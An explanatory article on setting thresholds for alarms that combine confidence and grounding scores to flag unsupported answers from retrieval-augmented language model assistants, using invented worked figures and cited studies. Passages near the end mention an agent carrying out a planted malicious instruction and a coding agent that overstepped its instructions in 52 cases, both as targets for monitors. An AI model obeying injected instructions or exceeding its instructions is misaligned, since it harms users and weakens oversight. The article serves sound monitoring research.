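# Choosing and testing thresholds for alarms that combine several scores in language model monitoring

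## What a combined alarm is made of

Many companies now use language models to answer questions from staff and customers, but nobody has time to read every answer and find the bad ones. A monitor is software that checks each answer and raises an alarm on those that look bad. It uses scores, which are numbers that measure properties of an answer, such as the model's confidence in it or how well the source documents support it. A combined alarm uses two or more scores. Its designer has to choose a threshold for each score and a rule for combining them, then test on real cases how often the alarm is right.

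### From an answer to an action

The usual setting is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system picks passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model answers from them. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the manual for one commercial monitor, explains that a model needs these passages because it has no access to private data, or to anything newer than its training, unless someone supplies it.

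The monitor then computes its scores. A confidence score estimates how sure the model is of its answer, using the probabilities it assigned to its own words, the agreement between repeated answers, or the model's own statement of how sure it is. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) put a range of such measures on a common scale from 0 to 1. These measures don't need the source documents, unlike a grounding score, which estimates how well those documents support the answer.

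A monitor turns a score into a decision with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes. Bouchard and Chauhan flag an answer whenever its confidence score s is below the threshold τ. The operator then chooses what to do with the flagged answer. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study alarms that go off while the model is still writing, and they mention halting the answer, passing it to a stronger checker and calling in a person. Microsoft's monitor can also rewrite the offending passage to match the sources, and an operator may have the model answer again. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) send high-confidence answers out automatically and uncertain ones to a human reviewer.

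Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, offers the whole chain as a product. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that the filter computes a grounding score and a relevance score, which measures whether the response addresses the question. With both thresholds at 0.7, the filter is a simple combined alarm that blocks every response scoring below 0.7 on either. The operator can also turn off blocking and only record the detections. The grounding check has two versions, and the stricter one gives lower scores to reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so the same response can get different scores. AWS therefore tells customers who switch versions to test their thresholds again. This advice applies well beyond Bedrock, because a threshold is meaningful only in relation to the score it is applied to.

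### Unsupported, false and confident

Researchers usually call a bad answer a "hallucination", but they use the word for different properties, and an answer can have one without the other. An answer is unsupported if it contains at least one claim that the given sources do not back, and false if at least one of its claims is wrong about the world.

Suppose someone asks a company's assistant how long the office laptops are under warranty, and the retrieved document gives three years. The answer "three years, or five if you register the machine" is unsupported if the document has nothing about registration, even if the extra detail is right. The answer "three years" is fully supported, but it is false if a new contract has since changed the warranty and nobody updated the document. A grounding score can't detect that error because it only compares the answer with the document.

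Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formally distinguish unsupported answers from false ones. An answer is unsupported if it contains a claim that the sources do not entail. It is false if it contains a claim that the sources contradict, or a specific, checkable claim that is untrue. In their experiment, the choice of definition greatly changed how many answers an automated judge flagged. Three small models each answered 300 general-knowledge questions, and a human annotator marked each of the 900 answers as false or not. Automated judges, including GPT-5.4, then marked the same answers. When GPT-5.4 was asked whether a reference answer supported the response, it flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator had accepted. When it was asked about falsehood instead, it flagged 40. The references were only short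 answers, so nearly any elaboration went beyond them, and whole company documents would presumably support more.

Checking answers against retrieved passages is also imperfect, because an answer can be correct even when the passages don't support it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that leading models of the time still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages did not hold enough information to answer the question. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight legal assistants. For one built on GPT-5, 36.2% of answers about European data protection law contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, but only 5.3% contained a contradicted one. This comparison is rough, because some of the other systems have a higher rate for contradictions alone than for the category that should include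 them, which suggests that the two rates are based on different labels.

An alarm that detects unsupported claims is therefore poor at detecting false ones. It may still be the right alarm for an assistant whose job is to answer from documents, since a claim that the reader cannot check against those documents is a fault there even if it is true. Valjakka and colleagues, who object to confusing support with truth in general-knowledge tests, accept that support is often the proper target in RAG. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, argues for keeping the two apart because they need different remedies.

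Confidence is also a separate matter. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count a response as confident if it does not openly express doubt, and they consider confident errors more dangerous because the reader gets no cue to check. Only 35% of the papers they audited define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, give examples of such errors in document work. They asked three commercial tools about 300 documents on the TikTok litigation and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. Few involved invented names or figures. More often the tool described an article as "written for a general audience" without evidence in the text, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. "Confident" here refers to the tone of the writing, and the 30% rate is only indicative because the study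 covered one topic and used one annotator.

A model's tone can disagree with its confidence score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that 30 models stated with the probability they assigned to the chosen answer. Across individual items, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. So "confident" needs to be defined by a particular score. A confident but unsupported answer is an unsupported answer whose confidence score is above the chosen threshold.

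### An invented assistant

Take an invented assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day from company documents. All its figures are made up. Each day 4,000 of its answers are unsupported and 96,000 are supported. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are bad before anyone consults an alarm, is thus 4%. Of the unsupported answers 60% are confident, and of the supported ones 80% are. The grounding score falls below its threshold for 80% of the unsupported answers and 8% of the supported ones. An alarm on either score alone gives these results:

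| Alarm (invented assistant) | Unsupported answers flagged, of 4,000 | Supported answers flagged, of 96,000 | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1,600 | 19,200 | 40% | 20% | 7.7% |
| Low grounding | 3,200 | 7,680 | 80% | 8% | 29.4% |

The detection rate, also called recall, power or the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of good cases that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are raised by bad cases. The low-confidence alarm goes off 20,800 times a day, and 1,600 of those alarms are raised by bad cases, so its precision is about 1 in 13.

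The low-grounding alarm is much better, and yet seven in ten of its alarms are false. The base rate is to blame: 8% of 96,000 is more than 80% of 4,000. With base rate b, detection rate d and false alarm rate f,

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The precision of real tools also depends on the base rate. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models as detectors of faulty references in scientific papers. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the good ones. A little over half of the benchmark's entries are bad, so its precision there was about 71%. If only 2% of the references were bad, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of 4%.

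The invented base rate of 4% is on the low side. The legal assistants that Das and colleagues tested had an unsupported or contradicted claim in 8.3% to 48.3% of their answers, depending on the system and the body of law. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for financial assistants in Korean, estimates a hallucination rate of about 21.9% in a field test of a deployed service. This estimate is extrapolated from a sample. Assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as errors of some kind, and experts examined 434 of those and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. At a base rate of 21.9%, the invented low-grounding alarm would have a precision of 74% if its other two rates were unchanged. Precision should therefore be recalculated for each deployment.

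AUROC describes a score over all thresholds, whereas detection and false alarm rates describe it at only one. AUROC is the chance that a random bad case gets a more suspicious score than a random good one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. If the invented confidence score has only two values, high and low, an unsupported answer looks worse than a supported one in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs and ties with it in 56%, so the AUROC is 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60. The same calculation for the grounding score gives 0.86.

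A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, on an AI agent that had just received a planted malicious instruction. The probe's AUROC was 0.922. At a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once, far fewer than an operator would expect from that AUROC. However, the AUROC was calculated over single attempts, while the alarm rates apply to sets of ten attempts at one task. Gao had planned for at least 40 bad cases and considers the test too small to settle the matter.

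The invented figures also assume, for now, that the two scores are independent within the unsupported answers and within the supported ones. For example, an unsupported answer has an 80% chance of a low grounding score whether it is confident or hesitant. This assumption does not affect the alarms in the table, because each uses a single score, but it does affect any rule that uses both. Real scores may well violate it by failing on the same answers.

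### One answer or a rate over time

Each alarm in the table concerns a single answer, but an operator may also want an alarm on the assistant's behaviour over weeks. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes this as a move from asking whether an answer is good to asking whether the system has changed. The monitor computes a running statistic W from all the scores so far and raises the alarm the first time W exceeds a limit b.

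Suppose a reorganisation of the files raises the invented assistant's unsupported answers from 4,000 a day to 6,000. The low-grounding alarm then goes off 12,320 times a day instead of 10,880. No single alarm reveals this shift, but the daily count does, because chance alone would typically change the count by only about a hundred if the answers are independent. The shift also calls for a different response, since blocking individual answers doesn't fix the files. Xie suggests recalibration, an audit, or suspending the feature concerned.

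*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same mathematics within a single answer. The change to detect is the point where the model starts making things up, and the penalty for delay is the number of tokens (word pieces) that reach the user before the alarm.

### The order of the work

The operator first decides what counts as a bad case and how many alarms the staff can handle. That definition determines which scores are worth computing, because finding false answers requires evidence from outside the documents, whereas finding unsupported ones does not. The operator then chooses a rule for combining the scores, collects cases, and has people label them using the same definition of "bad". A judge that labels by support when the target is falsehood will produce the sort of errors that Valjakka and colleagues counted. The operator uses the labels to compute thresholds,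 then tests the finished rule on fresh cases, since thresholds tend to perform well on the cases used to set them. Once in use, the alarm needs maintenance because the questions, the documents and the model all change, and an old threshold may then let through answers that it used to stop.

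## Why an alarm on confidence alone misses confident but unsupported answers

An alarm on low confidence misses 2,400 of the invented assistant's 4,000 unsupported answers each day because their confidence is high. It also passes 76,800 supported answers that are just as confident. Of the 79,200 answers that pass, 3.0% are unsupported, compared with 4% of all answers. The alarm fires 20,800 times a day to achieve this small improvement.

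### What a confidence score measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so, indirectly, to every possible answer. Most confidence scores measure how concentrated those probabilities are. Entropy, one of the commonest, is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the options and p is the probability of each. It is close to zero when one option has nearly all the probability. The formula contains only the probabilities, so it can't distinguish a good favourite from a bad one. Suppose the model gives 95% to "three years" and 5% to "five years" when someone asks about the laptop warranty. If the two percentages were swapped, the entropy would be the same, although the document supports only "three years".

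Agreement between repeated answers has the same limitation. If the model gives a particular answer with probability p each time, then k independent samples all give that answer with probability p^k. For eight samples, this is 66% when p is 0.95 and 0.4% when p is 0.5, whether or not the answer is right. More samples don't help much when the model nearly always gives the same answer, since even fifty samples all agree 95% of the time at p = 0.999. Sampling can show that the model's answers vary, but it can't distinguish an error the model repeats every time from a consistent correct answer.

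A confidence alarm works only to the extent that a model's answers vary more across samples when they are bad than when they are good. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors where the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. All four types of detector in the study had serious trouble catching them. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more so, and therefore made up a larger share of the total.

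### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may give a confident wrong answer because it learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) ruled out this explanation by using only general-knowledge questions that the model had answered correctly every time in several attempts. They then asked the same questions in a different frame, for example as a child who wanted help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the model now answered wrongly. They measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

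The threshold separating certain answers from uncertain ones was the one that made the fewest mistakes, where a mistake was a wrong answer above it or a right answer below it. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above this threshold. Models with instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, did worse. About 20% of the raw Mistral-7B's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of 0.9 or more.

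Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold in a way that favoured confidence. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because an early trial with the natural proportions had given a lower threshold and let more errors pass as certain. An operator who sets the threshold to minimise the alarm's total mistakes on real traffic, where bad answers are rare, would have the same problem.

Any noisy score will overlap somewhat between right and wrong answers, so the high-certainty errors might have been due to chance. The researchers tested this by checking whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors under both frames. For Llama-3.1-8B on the TriviaQA question set, 27% of the questions that produced such an error under either frame did so under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was under 4%. The errors are therefore partly a stable property of the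 model and the question.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), replaced the odd frames with 56 prompts like those ordinary users write. It classified 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions as high-certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low did well on errors in general but much worse on these high-certainty errors.

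These percentages are shares of errors, and errors were uncommon. In one set of runs with such prompts, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 9.2% of the Natural Questions items it could answer correctly. Together, the two results imply that it made confident errors on between 2% and 4% of the questions it could answer. The models also answered in a few words, with no documents supplied.

### Unanimous and wrong

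Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied a task closer to the document setting. Wang gave three open models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, an excerpt from a company's financial filing and a question that required a calculation, such as a ratio or a year-on-year change. The main test used about 6,100 questions from the FinQA benchmark. Wang counted an answer as confident only if eight further answers to the same question all agreed with it.

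| Model | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% | 38% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% | 87% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% | 56% | 15% |

The four middle columns are Wang's shares of all answers, and the last two are calculated from them, assuming every unsure answer raises an alarm. Between 5% and 19% of all answers were unanimous and wrong. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three models, but the alarm caught the smallest share of its errors because most of them were unanimous. The alarm caught nearly all of Llama's errors, but only because most of Llama's answers were unsure, including half of the correct ones. An operator who replaced Llama with Qwen would get more accurate answers, but the alarm would catch a much smaller share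 of the errors.

Raising the threshold can't catch the unanimous errors, since a unanimous answer already has the highest possible score. A different confidence score might still separate them from correct answers, so Wang tested four that took little compute on the unanimous group. Three were based on token probabilities, and the fourth on asking the model whether its own answer was true. The best reached an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.63 on FinQA, depending on the model. A classifier trained on all four did little better, at 0.54 to 0.65. Some decline was to be expected, because selecting answers on one confidence score removes much of the variation in the others. But an operator has to work with the same kind of selected group once the alarm has removed the unsure answers.

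The model's internal activations still held some of the information, and a probe on them had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 in the same group. This result is weaker than it looks, because a probe on a network with random weights reached about 0.63 in a pilot test using only surface features of the text. On TAT-QA, a second and easier financial benchmark, the unanimous group contained only 44 to 74 wrong answers per model, too few to establish the probe's advantage.

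Wang labelled answers as right or wrong, but in this task a wrong number is usually also unsupported, because the filing determines the correct result. In 38% to 53% of the confident errors, the model picked out the right figures from the filing but calculated incorrectly. In another 27% to 38%, it missed at least one figure it needed, for instance by reading the wrong year. Every number in such an answer may come from the filing even though the filing doesn't support the conclusion.

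### Questions that have no answer

An assistant can also go wrong by answering a question it should have declined or corrected. If someone asks why the company shortened its laptop warranty when it never did, any explanation is unsupported. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether confidence detects such cases. Five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered both answerable and unanswerable questions. Their responses fell into three groups: right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions.

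Confidence separated right answers from wrong answers and unanswerable questions, but barely separated the last two from each other. For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, average confidence in standard deviations was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Even a classifier trained on two confidence measures distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, and the largest model had the lowest value. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

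In that benchmark, confidence can still flag an unanswerable question, because the model's confidence is about as low there as on its ordinary errors. Confidence lost this advantage in Wagner's second test, which used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, half of them with a false premise. Confidence detected the false premises with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58, close to guessing, and the models wrote equally fluent explanations whether or not the premise was true.

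Asking the models whether the premise was sound worked only a little better. Four scored 0.64 to 0.67, and the fifth answered yes for nearly every question and scored 0.43, worse than guessing. Probes on the models' activations scored 0.69 to 0.78, depending on the model and the type of probe, while a classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.59.

Confidence does help detect some unanswerable questions. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about countries with made-up names, its confidence dropped, giving an AUROC of 0.90. Wagner attributes the drop to the model recognising the names as fictional. Company questions with a false premise are probably more like the Reddit questions, because they mention real products and policies. Wagner sets separate thresholds for wrong answers and unanswerable questions because they need different signals.

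### Stated confidence in larger models

An operator who uses a model through an API may not see its token probabilities, but can ask the model to state its confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, did this with the flagship models of six companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The models searched a folder of invented financial documents, answered 41 questions three times each, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the models stated a confidence for 167 wrong answers. It was 80 or more for 120 of them (72%) and below 50 for only 15.

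When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol reported a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers, but 21 of them were wrong. An alarm set to go off when confidence fell below 90 would have missed all 21.

The 72% is probably too high, however, because of grading errors. The automatic grader looked for the expected text or number and rejected some correct answers in another form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Two questions conflicted with their source documents, and a third required a detail that it hadn't asked for. Under a provisional rescoring, the share fell to about 50%. Grading errors like these inflate the number of confident errors in particular, because a correct answer that the grader rejects is usually a confident one. The same caution applies to Wang, who estimates that 4% to 6% of the labels are wrong, which is about as large as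 Llama's whole share of confident errors.

Readers see only the wording of the assistant's answers, which is an even weaker signal. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open models, most of them far larger than Wang's. They asked each question once in full and once with its subject removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest, getting 52% of those answers wrong.

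Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, but hedging detected errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56. Wrong guesses about a missing subject contained a hedge about as often as wrong answers to complete questions.

Sadi and colleagues also changed 247 of these labels before the analysis, after finding that both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The raters at first agreed poorly on what counted as a hedge, with a kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They reached full agreement only after rereading the definitions and scoring again. Those definitions count plain statements as unhedged, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely".

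Models state high confidence partly because of how companies train and use them. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Instruction tuning also made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy. If the shift in confidence were uniform, an operator could offset it by raising the alarm's threshold by the same amount. But no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when both have the same confidence, as they did for GPT-5.6-sol.

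Allowing a model to admit ignorance removes many errors, but those that remain may be harder for a confidence alarm to detect. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on two open models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. They studied errors that persisted under every rewording of the question without the model ever expressing doubt. These made up 36% of the initially wrong answers when the instructions asked only for an answer, and 4% when they also allowed "I don't know". On average, the detectors missed 34% of these errors under the first instructions and 50% under the second, though miss rates varied so much between detectors that these averages are only a rough guide. The detectors gave their highest scores to replies that already admitted uncertainty, where readers have little need for an alarm.

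### When the documents are in the prompt

Most of these studies labeled an answer by whether it was right or whether the question had an answer, not by whether documents supported it. Most also used small open models. They show that confident errors are common and that confidence scores are bad at detecting them, but they don't show what share of an operator's unsupported answers will be confident, so each operator has to measure that share.

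*I Don't Know* (2026) compared systems that answer from retrieved passages, using 30 questions with relevant, incomplete or irrelevant passages. The systems almost always replied that they didn't know when the passages were irrelevant. When the passages were incomplete, the plain system built on a GPT model still answered 19 of the 30 questions confidently, compared with 22 when the passages were relevant. The plain system built on a Mistral model dropped from 19 to 8. The sample is small, but the results suggest that incomplete passages are more dangerous than irrelevant ones, because they give the model enough material for a fluent answer.

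*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) identifies a mechanism that makes entropy less reliable when the prompt contains documents. It begins with induction heads, parts of the model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. They help the model answer from a document and normally lower entropy because the copied token becomes very likely. Disabling the five strongest induction heads made the correct answers less probable and raised the entropy.

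The same heads also seem to activate "entropy neurons" in the model's last layer, which raise entropy again. These neurons add a large amount to the model's internal signal without favouring any particular token. The model then rescales the signal to a standard size, which shrinks the differences between the tokens' scores. For example, if the two leading tokens have scores of 4 and 1, the first gets 95% of the probability they share. If rescaling halves both scores, the first gets only 82% and the entropy more than doubles, although the model still chooses the same token.

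An answer copied faithfully from the document can therefore look uncertain. This causes false alarms, and it also leads to misses because an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to make the threshold more tolerant. Experiments support both links, since disabling the induction heads weakened the entropy neurons, and disabling the entropy neurons lowered the entropy. It is less certain how much of entropy's poor performance these links explain, because copying still lowers entropy overall.

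Confidence scores performed poorly when Kuleshova and colleagues tested them on RAGTruth, a benchmark whose labels record whether the source supports the text. Across three older models, the highest entropy at any point in the response detected unsupported answers to questions with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67, and unsupported summaries with 0.54 to 0.61. A score based on the probability of the response did somewhat better on questions (0.67 to 0.75) and worse on summaries (0.51 to 0.61). Reducing the entropy score when the induction heads were active raised the AUROC on questions from 0.65 to 0.72 for one model and from 0.62 to 0.73 for another.

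Models that describe pictures provide a cleaner test of support, because an object is either in the image or not. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 object mentions from captions by the LLaVA model. Three confidence measures together detected the absent objects with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73. The type of object and its position in the caption, which are unrelated to the model's certainty, reached 0.79. A classifier that combined the confidence measures with data on where the model's attention went reached 0.93 to 0.94 across six models.

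Yang and colleagues also covered up objects that the model had correctly mentioned. Attention to the image then fell in some parts of the model. In other parts, attention to the caption so far increased, which allowed the sentence to continue smoothly without the visual evidence. The probability of the next word depends on both the image and the caption so far, so a word can be very likely just because it fits the sentence. Something similar may happen when a text model fills in a policy detail in the usual way although the document doesn't state it, but this experiment covered only images.

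### Where confidence still helps

Confidence is still useful. In Wagner's experiment, a confidence-based classifier separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. Across all of Wang's answers, asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.66 to 0.73, and agreement between the eight samples gave 0.65 to 0.84. These figures cover both the unanimous group, where simple scores such as these are close to guessing, and the unsure group, where they still work. Among the unsure answers, the best simple score reached 0.61 to 0.69. On the unsure answers in TAT-QA, the classifier that combined the simple scores beat the probe for all three models.

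The usefulness of a confidence alarm also depends heavily on the model. In Sánchez's folder with irrelevant documents, an alarm on any stated confidence below 90 would have caught 14 of Fable 5's 23 wrong answers, but it would also have flagged 23 of its 95 right ones. The same alarm would have caught 4 of GPT-5.6-sol's 26 wrong answers. These counts use the original grading and leave out the few answers without a stated confidence.

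The hypothetical assistant's hesitant answers are more than twice as likely to be unsupported as its confident ones, so the confidence score is worth keeping. But finding the 2,400 answers that are confident and unsupported requires a grounding score, which is also sometimes wrong.

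## Deciding what the alarm must catch and how many alarms are affordable

The operator of the invented assistant can choose as the alarm's target either all 4,000 unsupported answers a day or only the 2,400 that are also confident. This choice comes before setting a threshold because it determines which alarms count as correct. The low-grounding alarm flags 3,200 unsupported answers, of which 1,920 are confident and 1,280 hesitant. All 3,200 are hits if the target is any unsupported answer, which gives a precision of 29.4%. If the target is only confident unsupported answers, the 1,280 hesitant ones become false alarms, and precision at the same threshold falls to 17.6%.

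An operator who wants to catch only confident but unsupported answers would change the rule so that the alarm goes off when grounding is low and confidence is high. On the invented figures, this rule raises 8,064 alarms a day instead of 10,880. It catches 80% of the confident but unsupported answers but only 48% of all unsupported answers, so a detection rate means little unless the operator states the target.

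The narrower target is preferable for two main reasons. Readers are less likely to check an answer that sounds sure. And many operators already filter for low confidence, so a new alarm only has to cover what that filter misses.

These reasons call for different confidence scores. An operator who worries about readers should define "confident" by an answer's wording, because that is what readers react to. An operator who wants to catch what a filter misses should use that filter's own score and threshold, because the score can disagree with the wording. Without a filter, the narrower target leaves out 1,600 unsupported answers a day in the invented case, which makes sense only if readers do check hesitant answers.

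### What a review is worth

Suppose that a human review of one answer counts as a loss of 2 and an unsupported answer that reaches the reader counts as a loss of 40, again in invented units. If an answer has probability p of being unsupported, letting it through loses 40p on average, while reviewing it loses 2 whatever the reviewer finds. Review is the better choice when 40p > 2, or when p is above 5%. At p = 5%, the operator accepts 19 wasted reviews, on average, for every unsupported answer caught.

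Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general formula. The cost-minimising threshold is

t = (F − G) / (F − G + M − C),

where F is the cost of a false alarm, G the cost of letting a good answer through, M the cost of a miss and C the cost of a correct alarm. With F = 2, G = 0, M = 40 and C = 2, this gives 2/40 again. Textbooks often use a shorter version, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. It gives 2/42, or 4.8%, because it treats a correct alarm as free.

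The short formula suits an alarm that blocks answers automatically, since blocking a bad answer does roughly no harm and blocking a good one deprives the reader of something useful. It doesn't suit human review, because a review takes the same amount of the reviewer's time even when the alarm is right. Elkan similarly notes that refusing a bank loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The difference between 4.8% and 5% hardly matters, but the gap widens as the cost of a review rises. If a review cost 20 instead of 2, the right threshold would be 50%, but the short formula would give 33%.

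Both formulas need a probability, and a grounding score of 0.3 does not mean that the answer has a 30% chance of being supported. The operator first has to calibrate the score by using labelled cases to find what share of answers at each score are unsupported. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that no rule based on the score alone does better than comparing these calibrated probabilities with the cost threshold. If the probability always moves in one direction as the score rises, the operator can instead set the threshold on the raw score, at the point where the probability reaches 5%.

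But calibration only makes the risk estimates right on average. Suppose that 4% of the answers with a certain grounding score are unsupported, and that these answers respond to two kinds of question. Two thirds of the answers are to the first kind and have a 1% risk of being unsupported, while the rest have a 10% risk. The 5% rule would skip all of them, although a third are worth reviewing. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the error from such mixing "grouping loss". No threshold on that one score can remove it, but adding a second score may.

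In the invented example, 29.4% of the low-grounding answers are unsupported, compared with 0.9% of the others, so the rule is to review the low-grounding answers and let the others through. This costs 53,760 a day, of which 21,760 is for reviews and 32,000 is for the 800 unsupported answers that the alarm misses. Having no alarm would cost 160,000 a day for the 4,000 unsupported answers, and reviewing every answer would cost even more, at 200,000.

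### When unsupported answers are rare

Suppose the operator improves the search system, and the share of the invented assistant's answers that are unsupported falls from 4% to 0.4%. The low-grounding alarm still catches 80% of them and still flags 8% of the supported answers. It goes off 8,288 times a day, and only 320 of those alarms are correct. Precision has dropped from 29.4% to 3.9%, below the 5% needed to break even. The reviews would cost 16,576 a day and save 12,800, so the operator would do better to switch the alarm off or make it stricter. With these costs, the alarm pays for itself only when at least about 0.5% of answers are unsupported.

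Elkan proved a theorem for correcting probabilities when the base rate changes. In terms of odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, the correction is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

The odds that a low-grounding answer was unsupported were 3,200 to 7,680, or 0.417. The base-rate odds fell from 0.0417 to 0.0040, and reducing 0.417 by the same ratio gives new odds of 0.040, or a probability of 3.9%. This correction is valid only if the score distributions within the unsupported answers and within the supported ones have not changed. A better search system might well change these distributions, for example by fixing the easy failures and leaving those the grounding score has trouble detecting.

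Developers of safety classifiers face much lower base rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They weighted ordinary traffic so heavily because attacks are very rare.

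The weights apply to error rates, so a tenfold weight on the false alarm rate does not make one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack. The false alarm rate is a share of harmless requests, the miss rate is a share of attacks, and there are usually far more harmless requests than attacks. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, these weights would make one missed attack as bad as 100 false alarms. Converted in the same way, the invented costs give the false alarm rate 1.3 times the weight of the miss rate when 4% of answers are unsupported, and 13 times when 0.4% are.

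### More alarms than reviewers

Suppose the invented operator's staff can review 3,000 answers a day, but the low-grounding alarm goes off 10,880 times. If the staff pick 3,000 of the alarms at random, they will find about 880 unsupported answers, or 22% of the day's total, even though the alarm's detection rate is 80%. A perfect alarm would still go off 4,000 times, one for each unsupported answer, so review alone can stop at most three quarters of them.

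Under such a limit, the 5% rule still identifies which answers are worth reviewing, but the operator must rank them by expected harm to decide which to review first. That ranking depends on how the operator combines the scores. Reviewing one more low-grounding answer would save 11.8 on average and cost 2, so on these figures the operator should hire more reviewers before tightening the threshold.

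A cheaper solution is to put a second automatic check between the alarm and the staff. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. On 10,000 real agent actions from use by Anthropic's staff, a fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower check, in which the model reasons about each flagged action, reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the slower check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is imprecise with so few cases, but a second check that can only cancel alarms typically reduces false alarms at the expense of more misses.

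An operator can also accept more refusals of safe requests in exchange for fewer reviews and fewer unsafe answers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tuned a filter with three thresholds that refuses some requests and sends others on for a review of the model's output. When the filter could refuse up to 4% of safe requests, the assistant answered 3.9% of the unsafe ones and 3.0% of all requests went to review. When it could refuse up to 10%, these figures fell to 2.1% and 0.7%. There were only 250 safe prompts, so the 4% limit amounts to ten refusals, and refusals exceeded the limit on held-out prompts.

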